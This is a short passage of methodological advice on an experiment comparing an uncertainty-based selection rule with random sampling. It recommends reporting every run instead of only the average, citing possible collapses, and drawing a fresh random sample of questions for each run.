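A larger training set might make runs more alike and reduce this number. A single collapse like those in Oh and colleagues' experiments would increase it, so the researchers should report every run, not only the average. They should also draw a new random sample of questions for each run in the random arms. Otherwise they would compare the uncertainty rule with just one sample, which might be unusually good or bad.
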